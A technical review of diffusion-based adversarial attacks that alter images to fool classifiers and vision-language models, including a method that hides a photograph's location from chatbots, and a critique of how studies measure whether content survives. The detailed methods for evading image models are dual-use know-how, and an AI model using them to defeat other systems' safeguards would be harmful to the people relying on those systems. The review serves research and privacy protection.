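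An editor may not need to remove the protective alteration. Hong and colleagues (2025) report in *DIA* that AdvDM and PhotoGuard are much less effective against editing that starts with DDIM inversion, which is also the first step in most of the attacks on classifiers.

### Hiding where someone took a photograph

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can often use the buildings, plants and light in a photograph to work out where it was taken. The September 2026 paper *Hiding in Plain Sight* uses a diffusion model to prevent this. The method has to mislead commercial chatbots whose gradients outsiders cannot compute.

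The surrogate is GeoCLIP, a network that matches photographs with coordinates. The method picks a false location G′ in another region or country, inverts the photograph and changes the latent during denoising. With V for GeoCLIP's image features and P for its location features, the gradient at each step is

$$g_t = \nabla_{z_t}\Big[1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(V(x_t), P(G')\big) + \gamma_{TV}\, L_{TV}(x_t) + \gamma_{edge}\, L_{edge}(x_t, x_{t+1})\Big]$$

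x_t is the picture that the decoder produces from the half-noisy latent. The method averages this gradient with earlier ones, and repeats the whole denoising run 15 times. It starts at step 30 of 50, which is 60% of the way to noise and much deeper than DiffAttack goes.

Two terms are meant to keep the scene recognisable. L_TV adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages grain. L_edge compares edge strength in the current picture with edge strength one denoising step earlier, so that L_TV doesn't blur the edges.

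Neither term compares the result with the original photograph. A blank picture would have the lowest possible L_TV. An edge that fades by 2% at each of 30 steps keeps only 55% of its strength, yet L_edge never measures a change of more than 2%. The paper lists no values for the two weights and reports no test of the method without these terms, so the inversion and the size of the steps may be the main reasons the photograph stays intact. Replacing x_{t+1} in L_edge with the unaltered reconstruction at the same step, as DiffAttack does with its attention maps, would be a simple way to keep the edges close to those in the photograph.

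The main test uses everyday photographs with people in them, taken in private spaces.

| Model | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Guesses within 1 km, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 km, 171 km | 6 km, 54 km | 19.1%, 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 km, 133 km | 5 km, 41 km | 19.4%, 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 km, 343 km | 18 km, 26 km | 18.2%, 3.0% |
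| GPT-4.1 | 27 km, 175 km | 11 km, 41 km | 16.8%, 4.3% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 190 km, 437 km | 60 km, 327 km | 6.9%, 0% |

The last column matters most to someone worried about a stalker, and it shows the strongest result. The average errors overstate the method's effect, because a few guesses on the wrong continent can raise them sharply. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average error grew elevenfold, but the median rose only from 18 to 26 km. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

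GPT-5 located 8% to 10% of the photographs to within 1 km after pixel attacks limited to changes of 8 levels out of 255. The diffusion method's advantage mostly disappears at 25 km, where GPT-5 correctly located 33.2% of the photographs altered by the diffusion method and 32.6% of those altered by the best pixel attack.

The protected photographs also looked better than those from the pixel attacks. Three raters gave them averages above 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness and for similarity to the original, where a 5 for similarity meant that they could hardly tell the two apart. An owner would make the same comparison, but three raters are few, and they presumably hadn't taken the photographs. An owner may notice changes that they missed, such as a different colour on the front door.

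According to the paper, the method doesn't preserve small text. An owner may dislike this, but a blurred street sign also hides the location. Some of the protection may therefore come from detail that the autoencoder would lose even without the attack. Testing photographs passed through the generator without a push towards a false location would show how much.

Ordinary processing had a mixed effect on the protection. After the researchers shrank the photographs to 1,080 pixels and saved them as JPEGs at quality 85, the average error rose from 194 to 208 km for GPT-5 and from 135 to 161 km for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper counts this as slightly stronger protection, but the share of guesses within 1 km also rose, from zero to 3.3% for GPT-5 and 10% for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper describes a subset of 150 photographs, yet every percentage in this test is a multiple of 3.33%, which would fit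 a sample of 30. If so, the increases amount to one photograph for GPT-5 and three for Claude Opus 4.5.

Cleaning with a diffusion model weakened the protection more. It cut the average error to 50 km for GPT-5 and 43 km for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 20 km and 24 km for unprotected photographs.

Owners who want to hide the state or country can use an optional extension that repaints houses, trees and plants. The extension steers the repainting with the same gradient and changes the scene less than ordinary inpainting with the same prompt. On the everyday photographs, ordinary inpainting hid the state better against four of the five models. The exception was GPT-5, which named the right state for 40% of the photographs with the extension and 47% with ordinary inpainting. The extension hid the country better against three of the five models, but GPT-5 still named the right country for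 80% of the photographs.

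## Checking whether the content survived

Papers on these attacks usually cite FID, LPIPS or an image quality score as evidence that the content survived, because a program can compute these in minutes. None of them directly measures whether people would still give the picture the same label, whether the layout is the same, or whether the picture looks edited. Studies with human raters can measure all three if they ask about each separately.

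### FID compares sets

To compute FID, a tester passes two sets of images through a neural network and records the features of each image. The formula uses only the mean m and the covariance Σ of the features in each set:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID never compares a picture with its own original. If an attack swapped the photographs in a set, so that each became a perfect copy of a different one, no picture would keep its content, but the set and its FID would stay the same. A single failure also has little effect on FID, because changing one picture in a thousand moves the mean by only a thousandth of the change in that picture's features.

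FID can also be a misleading measure of realism. The SCOOTER study by Fazlija and colleagues tested DiffAttack, ACA, AdvPP and three attacks that change colours. It applied FID's formula to features from DINOv2, a newer network, and had people rate how modified the pictures looked. In this table, the last column is the difference between the average ratings of unaltered and altered photographs, so a larger gap means a more visible attack. The image counts follow from the attacks' success rates.

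| Attack | Altered images | Fréchet distance | Gap in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF (colour) | about 2,730 | 147 | 2.72 |
| cAdv (colour) | about 910 | 548 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | about 1,340 | 696 | 2.39 |
| ACA | about 1,270 | 793 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv (colour) | about 420 | 1,329 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | about 240 | 1,865 | 1.11 |

The distance ranks the attacks in almost exactly the reverse order of how hard they were for people to spot. NCF's recolourings got the best distance even though they were the easiest to spot, and AdvPP's pictures got the worst even though they were the hardest.

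Differences in the number of images may explain part of this. Fazlija and colleagues used every picture that fooled the classifier, so their largest set is eleven times the size of the smallest. Fréchet distances tend to come out too high for small sets, so sets of equal size would give a fairer comparison. For the same reason, comparing the FID of a small test set with a published figure for a thousand images would be misleading.

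### LPIPS and CLIP compare pairs

LPIPS compares each altered picture with its own original, so it would detect the swapped photographs. But it averages the differences over the whole picture, which can hide a small change that matters. If altered lettering on a sign covers 1% of the picture and has a local difference of 0.6, it adds only 0.006 to the score. A faint texture change with a local difference of 0.1 across the whole picture adds 0.1, even though it leaves the content intact.

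CLIP similarity, which compares two pictures' overall features, has a different weakness. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) started from photographs of 26 specific animals and objects, such as one long-eared corgi. For each one, every attack tried to make ResNet-50 give each of 30 chosen wrong labels, which produced 780 pictures per attack. Five people judged whether each picture showed the same item as the originals.

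| Attack | Judged the same item | CLIP similarity | Quality score (NIMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 18.6% | 0.87 | 3.79 |
| ACA | 28.1% | 0.79 | 4.45 |
| DiffAttack | 75.8% | 0.81 | 4.06 |
| AdvPP | 80.4% | 0.86 | 4.52 |

(The paper calls AdvPP "ProbAttack". Andi Zhang is the lead author of both papers.)

NCF has the highest CLIP similarity and the lowest human score. CLIP probably still recognises a dog after NCF has turned it red, while a person who has just seen the original brown dog may say it's a different dog.

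Aiming at one particular wrong label may have led to larger changes than usual. Even so, ResNet-50 gave the chosen label to only 6% of ACA's pictures, so most of ACA's pictures in this test lost the item without achieving the attack's goal.

### Quality scores ignore the original

NIMA is a no-reference score, meaning it rates a picture without comparing it to the original. In the ACA paper, Chen and colleagues used five such scores, and ACA's pictures did better than the unaltered photographs on all five.

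| | NIMA | HyperIQA | MUSIQ-AVA | MUSIQ-KonIQ | TReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.15 | 0.667 | 4.07 | 52.7 | 82.0 |
| Reconstructed, no attack | 5.15 | 0.672 | 4.08 | 52.6 | 81.8 |
| ACA | 5.54 | 0.691 | 4.37 | 56.1 | 85.1 |

The reconstructions scored about the same as the photographs, so the improvement came from the changes that the attack made. Chen and colleagues sensibly suggest that the scoring networks learned from collections that include retouched photographs, and that ACA's changes resemble retouching. Stable Diffusion also generally makes good-looking pictures. A high score is therefore no evidence that the content survived, since a beautiful photograph of the wrong subject would score just as well.

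The result also depends on the original pictures. The photographs in the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues scored higher than the ImageNet ones on most of these measures, and in that study ACA's pictures scored below the originals on all seven. ACA's pictures still scored higher than DiffAttack's on six of the seven, although people recognised the item in DiffAttack's pictures far more often. A tester can use no-reference scores to find blurred or noisy pictures, but not to choose between attacks that claim to preserve content.

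### How the SCOOTER study worked

Fazlija and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Raters first had to read digits hidden in coloured dots, since colour-blind people might miss some of the changes, and then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The study kept 346 people who passed these tests and the later attention checks.

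Each person rated 106 pictures on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were unaltered ImageNet photographs, fifty came from a single attack and six were attention checks. Each diffusion-based attack had 50 raters, and the colour attacks had 61 to 74.

The source photographs were 2,966 ImageNet pictures with one labelled object each and no visible watermarks or filters. The victim, the classifier under attack, was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4 levels out of 255. It classified all the photographs correctly before the attack. Raters saw only altered pictures that had fooled it.

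To pass, an attack had to show that its pictures looked as real as the unaltered ones. An ordinary significance test can't show this. It looks for a difference, and it may find none simply because the study had too few raters. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. If d is the average rating of real pictures minus that of altered ones, the data must rule out both

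$$d < -0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad d > 0.2$$

at the usual 5% level. They chose the margin of 0.2 by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 raters from the first three studies. The average rating of unaltered photographs varied by up to about 0.2 between groups and the full sample. In the SemanticAdv study, for example, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around an average of 0.92. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings vary by chance, rather than the smallest difference that would matter to a viewer.

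### None of the six attacks passed

| Attack | Success on the victim | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

The choice of margin did not affect the verdict. Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the margin, and AdvPP would still have failed with a margin of 1.

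The gap between the ratings of the real and altered pictures is a better guide than the rating of the altered pictures alone. SemanticAdv's pictures were rated slightly higher than ACA's, but raters in the ACA study were also less sure about the real photographs, as were those in the AdvPP study. Both of these groups took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 for the others, so they apparently found the task harder.

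AdvPP looked best but rarely worked. Fazlija and colleagues ran it with its classifier weight c at 5, the mildest of the published settings, so a stronger setting would probably have fooled the victim more often and looked worse. (They also give the starting point in the released scripts, step 150 of 250, which the AdvPP paper leaves out.)

A seventh study tested an attack designed for transfer, GA-DMI-FSA, which uses several surrogate models and stops at the smallest change that works. Its pictures got almost the same rating as AdvPP's, −0.52, and also failed the equivalence test. Only 3.6% of them fooled the victim model.

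The attacks left different kinds of traces, which are useful to know when inspecting a set by eye:

- DiffAttack mostly changes edges in the background. It can leave surfaces unnaturally smooth and often damages written text.
- AdvPP slightly sharpens edges and deforms things in the background.
- ACA produces what amounts to a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original. The main object looks abstract and the background loses detail.
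- SemanticAdv gives pictures a greyish tint, cAdv adds patches of colour, and NCF often recolours the whole picture strongly.

The changes DiffAttack leaves in an image are consistent with how it tries to preserve content. Its self-attention loss works on a coarse grid, so it does little to protect lettering and doesn't stop surfaces from losing their fine texture.

### Can a program replace the raters?

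Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, the same task with instructions based on those for the human raters. It rated 95.8% of the unaltered photographs as real. It rated 88.7% of DiffAttack's pictures as modified, but only 61.4% of ACA's and 29.5% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while the human average was −0.52.

Rating all 2,966 photographs this way would cost about $5, compared with about $293 for a human study of one attack, so GPT-4o is a cheap first filter. If it flags most of a set as altered, the tester can fix the attack before paying human raters. But a set that it accepts may still look altered to people. A current model may do better, but a tester would first have to check it against human ratings. The published SCOOTER data make that check possible.

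The study also compared each picture's average human rating with its scores on 15 automatic measures that use the original picture, including LPIPS and SSIM. TOPIQ, a learned quality measure, did best overall. Its rank correlation with the human ratings (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.14 for ACA and 0.10 for AdvPP. No other measure, including LPIPS, did better on the three diffusion-based attacks.

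Noise in the ratings lowers such correlations, but it can't be the whole explanation. Each DiffAttack picture got only about two ratings on average, so its score depends heavily on who rated it. AdvPP's pictures got about ten ratings each and still had the lowest correlation of the three.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that no existing measure matches human perception well enough, which goes a little too far for LPIPS. LPIPS measures distance from the original, but the raters didn't see the originals next to the altered pictures. If ACA replaces one natural-looking street with another, LPIPS should be high and the raters should see nothing wrong. LPIPS correlates only weakly with the raters' judgments, so it can't replace a study of visible tampering, but it may still be a reasonable measure of how far a picture has moved from its original.

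### Did the robust victim make the pictures worse?

SCOOTER used a robust classifier, which was much harder to fool than the usual target. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the original papers report success rates of 96% for DiffAttack, 88% for ACA and 85% for AdvPP at the same setting. A robust classifier may force an attack to make larger changes, so pictures made against an ordinary one might look better.

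Fazlija and colleagues tried to answer this by testing the same pictures on four ordinary classifiers. They reasoned that if visible changes were peculiar to this victim, the ratings should be related to how many other classifiers a picture fools. They found almost no relation, with correlations ranging from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv.

I don't think this settles the matter.

 

All the pictures came from attacks on the robust classifier, so the test can't show how pictures made against an ordinary classifier would look. Finding out would require repeating both the attacks and the ratings, and Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of the ratings at about $1,750 for six attacks.

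Pictures made by attacking a less robust classifier could be about as good as those made by attacking a robust one, or better. ACA and DiffAttack run for a fixed number of rounds with fixed step sizes, so they can't change the latent much more against a robust classifier than against an ordinary one. However, the classifier can affect what kind of change they make. In the AdvPP paper, Zhang and colleagues generated digits guided only by a classifier. The shapes were indistinct with an ordinary classifier but clearly recognisable as digits with an adversarially trained one. An attack on a robust classifier may therefore add visible features of the wrong class.

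Other studies suggest that people also notice the changes when the victim is an ordinary model, though perhaps less easily. In AdvPP's own study, which used an ordinary ResNet-50, people could usually tell which picture in a pair had been altered. In the small study for *Latent Transfer Attack*, people took DiffAttack's pictures for originals more than half the time, though less often than they did real photographs. DiffAttack's average of −1.39 in SCOOTER suggests that far fewer of its pictures passed as originals there. SCOOTER's finding that people can see the changes probably holds more widely, but the gaps may differ in size elsewhere.

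Image size is another possible cause of the gaps. Fazlija and colleagues ran DiffAttack at 224×224 pixels and AdvPP at 256×256, while nearly all the unaltered photographs kept their original dimensions. Unless the study made the sizes uniform before showing the pictures, raters could have learned to recognise altered ones by their shape or blur. The study also had no group of photographs that went through the generator without an attack, so it can't separate the effect of the attack from the effects of resizing and compression.

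The raters were also unusually alert. They had just read about common signs of editing, half of the main pictures were altered, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Someone scrolling past the same pictures would probably notice less.

### What the raters didn't have to judge

SCOOTER measures visible tampering. Raters saw one picture at a time and usually never saw its original, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether the layout survived. The raters also didn't name the object, although the same researchers' formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires that people still give the image its original label.

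Whether the picture still shows the labelled object matters most for ACA. When Fazlija and colleagues tested ACA's pictures on the four ordinary classifiers, 53% fooled all four, compared with 17% of DiffAttack's and 2.5% of AdvPP's. ACA may transfer well between classifiers, or some of its pictures may no longer show the labelled object, in which case all four classifiers would be right to give a different label. People judged only a low share of ACA pictures to show the same item, so the second explanation is a real possibility, but we can't tell from either study how often this happened.

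### Studies that ask for the label

*NatADiff* (2025) presents an attack that generates new pictures close to the boundary between two classes, which makes checking their labels especially important. Twenty-two people looked at 60 pictures and said whether each showed the true class, the attack's target class, or neither. They chose the true class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%. About 9% of the judgments thus disagreed with the labels on which the attack's success rate depends.

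The answer options people are given affect the result. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a task with one button for each of ten classes and another for "Cannot tell". Without the "Cannot tell" button, people who recognise nothing would have to guess, and they would still pick the right class a tenth of the time, or half the time if there were only two classes.

ImageNet has a thousand classes, too many to show people as buttons. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) instead offers two candidate categories per picture and lets people mark each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. Sixty people gave enough answers for ten judgments on each of 1,008 pictures. Paying all 64 recruits $12 an hour for about 20 minutes would cost roughly $256 before fees, so checking the labels of a standard test set is affordable.

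### Studies that show pairs

In the usual paired test, people try to pick the altered picture from a pair. For *AUV-Fusion* (2025), an attack on shopping recommendations, 100 people looked at 50 pairs of original and altered product photographs. A score near 0.5 means they couldn't tell which was which.

This is a strict test of visible tampering, but it can miss a change of layout. If an attack replaces the street behind a tow truck with an equally natural street, people will see that the pictures differ but still have to guess which one is original, so the score would be 0.5, the same as for two identical pictures.

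Asking people whether the pictures show the same thing avoids this problem. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) describes a way to alter pictures of exercises so that AI systems answer them wrongly. Three people compared all 300 pairs of original and altered pictures, without knowing which was which, and judged whether the answerable content was the same. Of the judgments that weren't "unsure", 97.8% were "same". The average SSIM was only 0.58, which on its own might have suggested serious damage.

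Leaving out the "unsure" judgments can make a result look better than it is. If 100 of the 900 judgments had been "unsure", for example, only about 87% of all judgments would have been "same". A tester should report all three shares.

The wording of the question also matters. The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues presents a new attack that draws the same object in a new pose or place. People judged that 96.5% of the pictures from the attack's more cautious version showed the same object, but the attack doesn't keep the original layout at all.

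### A checking procedure

A tester can use three short tasks to check whether the label and layout survived and whether the tampering is visible. Each task should go to a different group of people, because someone who has seen the original will recognise the object more easily in the altered picture.

1. **Prepare the pictures.** Keep three versions of each photograph: the original, a reconstruction through the generator without an attack, and the altered picture. Give all three the same size and file format. Remove photographs that the target model already got wrong.

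2. **Screen them automatically.** Sort the altered pictures by LPIPS and look at the highest scores by eye, along with any picture that contains text or depends on colour for its label. Use FID only to compare sets of equal size made from the same photographs.

3. **Check the label.** Show each altered picture alone, with the original label, the classifier's wrong label, "neither" and "cannot tell" as options. Mix in unaltered photographs to see how often people miss the label anyway. Five people per picture give a usable majority.

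4. **Correct the success rate.** Count only pictures that the classifier gets wrong and most people still label correctly. If a classifier mislabels 600 of 1,000 pictures and 54 of those have lost their label, the success rate is 54.6% instead of 60%. If checking every success is too expensive, take a random sample of the successes. Finding no lost labels among 300 means that the true share is probably below 1%, while finding none among 60 only puts it below about 5%.

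5. **Check the layout.** Show the original and the altered picture side by side in random order. Ask whether the same objects are in the same places, with "same", "unsure" and "different" as answers, and ask what changed. Include pairs of originals and reconstructions to measure the generator's own effect, and a few pairs with a replaced background to make sure that people are looking at the whole picture.

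6. **Check for visible tampering.** Show single pictures of all three versions, never two versions of the same photograph to one person, and use SCOOTER's five-point scale. Choose the margin before collecting ratings, and test the altered pictures against the originals. If the reconstructions fail as well, a gentler attack won't fix the problem.

7. **Publish the results for each picture.** Other testers can then leave out the pictures that don't suit their purpose.

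## Comparing attacks at the same amount of visible change

Almost any attack fools more classifiers when its settings let it change the picture more. If one attack succeeds 75% of the time and another 60%, we can't tell from the success rates alone whether the first has a better method or just changed the pictures more.

### DiffAttack without its controls

Chen and colleagues used VGG-19 as the surrogate to compare DiffAttack with a strong pixel attack that combines momentum with random resizing and random changes to the picture's frequencies. At the usual settings, the pixel attack transferred much better than DiffAttack, but its pictures had a far higher FID. The researchers removed DiffAttack's structure controls to bring the two FIDs closer together.

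| | FID | Accuracy of four other convolutional networks | Accuracy of six transformers and MLP-Mixers | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 57.8 | 89.3% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| DiffAttack | 63.9 | 28.3% | 44.8% | 38.2% |
| DiffAttack, no structure controls | 96.2 | 21.8% | 27.9% | 25.5% |
| Combined pixel attack | 104.5 | 9.9% | 37.1% | 26.2% |

The controls reduce DiffAttack's effect by 12.7 points, or a fifth, and remove 84% of the excess FID. The reduction is 6.5 points on the convolutional networks, which resemble the surrogate, and 16.9 points on the transformers and Mixers, which don't. Larger changes to the picture seem to help most against classifiers that work differently from the surrogate.

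Chen and colleagues conclude that DiffAttack is superior once the FIDs match. Its lead of 0.8 points is weak evidence for that, and the lead depends on which classifiers are targeted. The pixel attack did better on all four convolutional networks, and DiffAttack did better on all six others. If the two groups had equal weight, the pixel attack would lead by 1.4 points. The two attacks are therefore roughly tied at an FID of about 100.

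DiffAttack has the advantage at the low end of the FID scale. TI-FGSM, a weaker pixel attack, had an FID of 66.6 and left the other classifiers with 65.1% accuracy. DiffAttack had an FID of 63.9 and left them with accuracy 27 points lower. This gap may overstate DiffAttack's advantage, because the strongest pixel attack ran only at its full limit of 16 levels per pixel. With a limit of 8, it would have had a lower FID and might still have reduced accuracy more than TI-FGSM did.

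Another test in the same paper happens to compare attacks with nearly equal success instead. With ResNet-50 and ViT-B together as surrogates, the pixel attack S²I-FGSM left the other classifiers with 23.9% accuracy, and DiffAttack left them with 24.0%. FID was 79.6 for S²I-FGSM and 63.6 for DiffAttack. This is good evidence that DiffAttack needs less change for the same result, at least as FID measures it. Their LPIPS scores differ much less. With VGG-19 as the only surrogate, LPIPS was 0.155 for S²I-FGSM and 0.150 for DiffAttack.

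### The main attacks in one table

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 compare a new attack with older ones: Jiang and colleagues on APA, Wang and colleagues on HAM, Zhao and colleagues on ObjectAdv, and Pan and colleagues on IDATA. Their published averages aren't comparable because they cover different sets of five to ten target models. But all four use the same thousand ImageNet photographs and include tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and MobileNet-v2, ViT-B and Swin-B among the targets. The success rates below are averages over those three targets. Without an attack, the three models mislabel about 8% of the photographs.

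| Attack | Paper with the figures | Success on the three targets | LPIPS | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectAdv | ObjectAdv | 44.5% | 0.053 | 15 s |
| ObjectAdv-I | ObjectAdv | 50.2% | 0.067 | 4.5 s |
| IDATA | IDATA | 64.5% | 0.133 | 13 GB |
| DiffAdvMAP | IDATA | 63.1% | 0.136 | – |
| DiffAttack | IDATA, ObjectAdv | 61.5% | 0.137 | 30 s, 14 GB |
| VENOM | ObjectAdv | 50.0% | 0.186 | 9 s |
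| HAM | HAM | 66.8% | 0.197 | 22 s |
| APA-GC | APA | 79.0% | 0.23 | – |
| DiffAttack | HAM | 60.9% | 0.237 | 30 s |
| APA-SG | APA | 64.4% | 0.25 | – |
| Diff-PGD with momentum | APA | 44.0% | 0.29 | – |
| ACA | APA | 58.0% | 0.37 | 125 s |
| ACA | HAM | 63.2% | 0.725 | over 200 s |

(ObjectAdv-I is a faster version that uses a single denoising step. DiffAdvMAP is a 2025 diffusion-based attack. The memory figure for DiffAttack and the time for ACA come from their original papers, and a dash means that the comparison tables give no cost.)

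Some attacks in this table can be compared without matching the amount of visible change, because one has both a higher success rate and a lower LPIPS than the other in the same paper. HAM beats DiffAttack in this way, and APA-GC beats APA-SG, Diff-PGD and ACA. ObjectAdv also beats DiffAttack with its mask, which has an LPIPS of 0.127 and succeeds 35.3% of the time on the three targets.

IDATA and DiffAttack have almost the same LPIPS scores, so they are already nearly matched in visible change. Over all ten targets, IDATA leads by 2 to 4 points with each of four surrogates. IDATA's loss includes LPIPS, so its LPIPS scores may understate how visible its changes are, but its FID is also slightly lower with every surrogate. IDATA's small lead therefore seems real.

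ObjectAdv and the full DiffAttack are harder to rank. ObjectAdv changes the picture much less but also succeeds much less often, and nobody has measured how often DiffAttack succeeds when its changes are limited to an LPIPS of 0.05.

For APA-GC, the VGG-19 test allows a rough comparison. DiffAttack without its controls succeeds 73.6% of the time on the same three targets. Its LPIPS in that test was probably near 0.37, the figure for ten inverted steps with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. APA-GC succeeds 79.0% of the time at an LPIPS of 0.23. The surrogates differ, but DiffAttack with its controls does about equally well with either one. So APA-GC's lead over DiffAttack probably doesn't come just from changing the picture more.

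### Why papers disagree about the same attack

The table contains two quite different LPIPS scores for DiffAttack and two for ACA, and the higher one comes from the paper on HAM in both cases. The FID and success rate that Wang and colleagues list for DiffAttack are close to the original ones, so the pictures were probably similar. Their version of LPIPS doesn't seem to be stricter in general either, because two colour attacks, cAdv and NCF, score about the same in their table as in other papers. Resizing could explain the difference. If they enlarged 224-pixel pictures before comparing them with larger originals, the blur would raise LPIPS for the diffusion-based attacks only. Whatever the cause, HAM's LPIPS of 0.197 can't be compared with APA-GC's 0.23.

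Success rates can differ even more. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ACA fools the same nine targets 62.3% of the time in the HAM paper and 36.5% in the IDATA paper. ACA's pictures may have lost more of their content in the HAM paper's tests, where their LPIPS was 0.71. Pictures that lose their content this way count as successes whichever surrogate the attack used.

Two papers report nearly reversed success rates for VENOM. Pan and colleagues list 43.3% on MobileNet-v2 and 68.5% on ViT-B, while Zhao and colleagues list 63.2% and 41.2%. The main table uses Zhao and colleagues' figures, which are more believable because VENOM's original paper gives 40.6% for ViT-B and attacks made with ResNet-50 usually transfer better to other convolutional networks than to transformers.

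Image size affects the comparison because it changes how often a classifier fails without any attack. Inception-v3 mislabels 4.8% of the unaltered photographs in the papers on ACA and APA but 19.5% in those on DiffAttack, HAM and IDATA. The photographs are 299 pixels wide, and Chen and colleagues shrank them to 224 for DiffAttack, which probably explains most of the difference. All these papers count images that were mislabeled before the attack as successes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA's success rate on Inception-v3 is 61.6% in its own paper and 69.4% in the paper on IDATA. Subtracting the error rates on unaltered images leaves 56.8 and 49.9 points, which reverses the order.

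The attacks also use different versions of Stable Diffusion. Chen and colleagues built ACA on version 1.4 with automatic captions as prompts, APA uses version 1.5, and IDATA uses version 2.0 with the class name as the prompt. No paper runs one attack on several versions, so it is unknown how much the version affects the results.

Tuning tends to favour the newest attack. Pan and colleagues ran the older attacks with their official or default settings, but chose IDATA's step size, loss weight and other settings based on its average success and LPIPS. Jiang and colleagues were fairer in one respect, adding momentum to Diff-PGD because APA and ACA both use it.

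The figures for DiffAttack in the papers on IDATA and ObjectAdv match the original 2023 figures almost digit for digit, so they were probably copied and don't confirm the original results. The ObjectAdv paper also lists DiffAttack's original FID of 62.6 beside figures for ACA (45.6) and ObjectAdv (26.8) that must come from a different reference set, so these figures aren't evidence that either attack beats DiffAttack.

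Comparisons also depend on what an average or a percentage refers to. The averages in the ObjectAdv paper include the surrogate, as do those for Inception-v3 in the IDATA paper. Wang and colleagues say that HAM improves transfer by 10–20%, but this is a relative figure. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the gain over DiffAttack is 6.2 percentage points.

### Do the changes survive a defence?

Cleaning the picture and adversarial training both work well against faint pixel noise. If a diffusion-based attack kept the picture intact only by making its changes equally faint, those changes would probably be just as easy to remove.

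Chen and colleagues tested this with the cleaning defence DiffPure. The attacks had full access to Inception-v3 but not to the cleaning step. Cleaning raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 47.0% on S²I-FGSM images, but only from 13.9% to 27.8% on DiffAttack images. This is probably because DiffAttack, like Diff-PGD, has to find changes that survive denoising.

Cleaning also causes errors of its own, which makes some attacks look more successful than they are. Jiang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained Inception-v3 with and without DiffPure, using ViT-B as the surrogate.

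| | Mislabelled without DiffPure | Mislabelled with DiffPure | Share of the attack's effect that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 6.8% | 15.4% | – |
| Diff-PGD with momentum | 32.1% | 27.4% | 47% |
| APA-SG | 66.8% | 63.0% | 79% |
| APA-GC | 72.5% | 71.2% | 85% |
| ACA | 59.8% | 63.7% | 91% |

The last column subtracts the errors on unaltered images. DiffPure more than doubles those errors, which makes ACA appear stronger when the defence is on. After the subtraction, DiffPure removes about a tenth of ACA's effect and only slightly more of APA-GC's. APA-GC stays much closer to the original picture, so preserving content evidently doesn't have to make an attack fragile.

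The results for HAM are hard to interpret because they have no row for unaltered images. Against DiffPure, HAM succeeds 83.9% of the time and the colour attack NCF 84.1%, though NCF succeeds only 31% to 39% of the time against the other defences. DiffPure itself may have caused many of these errors.

IDATA does best against the DiffPure defence in its own paper, where Mixer-B is both the surrogate and the defended classifier. DiffPure lowers IDATA's success rate by 6.8 points, from 96.4%, and DiffAttack's by 13.9 points, from 83.1%. However, the drops listed for DiffAttack and for the pixel attack DI-FGSM (52.4 points) exactly match those in the DiffAttack paper, where the classifier was Inception-v3. Pan and colleagues may have taken those two figures from the older test, so anyone relying on this comparison would need to run it again.

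Results on adversarially trained classifiers are more mixed. Most of the papers use the same Inception models, which date from 2018 or earlier, and the newer attacks fool them easily. With Mixer-B as the surrogate, IDATA fools four such models 62.8% of the time, compared with 47.5% for DiffAttack. This 15-point gap is much wider than the 3.5-point gap between the two attacks on ordinary classifiers.

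Jiang and colleagues also include a more recent robust classifier, a ViT-B that other researchers trained adversarially in 2023. It reverses their ranking:

| | Ordinary classifiers | Robust ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ACA | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| APA-SG | 66.2% | 45.6% |
| APA-GC | 74.8% | 42.1% |

ACA loses only 8 points against the robust model, while APA-GC loses 33. Robust classifiers probably rely more on features that people can see, and ACA changes those most. If so, preserving the picture weakens an attack more against a robust classifier than against an ordinary one. However, this result comes from only one robust model, and some of ACA's pictures may no longer match their original labels.

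### Running costs

The 2023 attacks were slow. DiffAttack took about 30 seconds per image and ACA about 125, even though ACA ran on a faster card, an A100. The pixel attacks in DiffAttack's test took between 0.2 and 5.5 seconds and used less than half a gigabyte of memory, compared with 14 gigabytes for DiffAttack. Chen and colleagues report that inverting the photograph and tuning the embeddings took 60 of ACA's 125 seconds, and the attack itself took the other 65. They expected faster samplers to cut the total to about 6 seconds.

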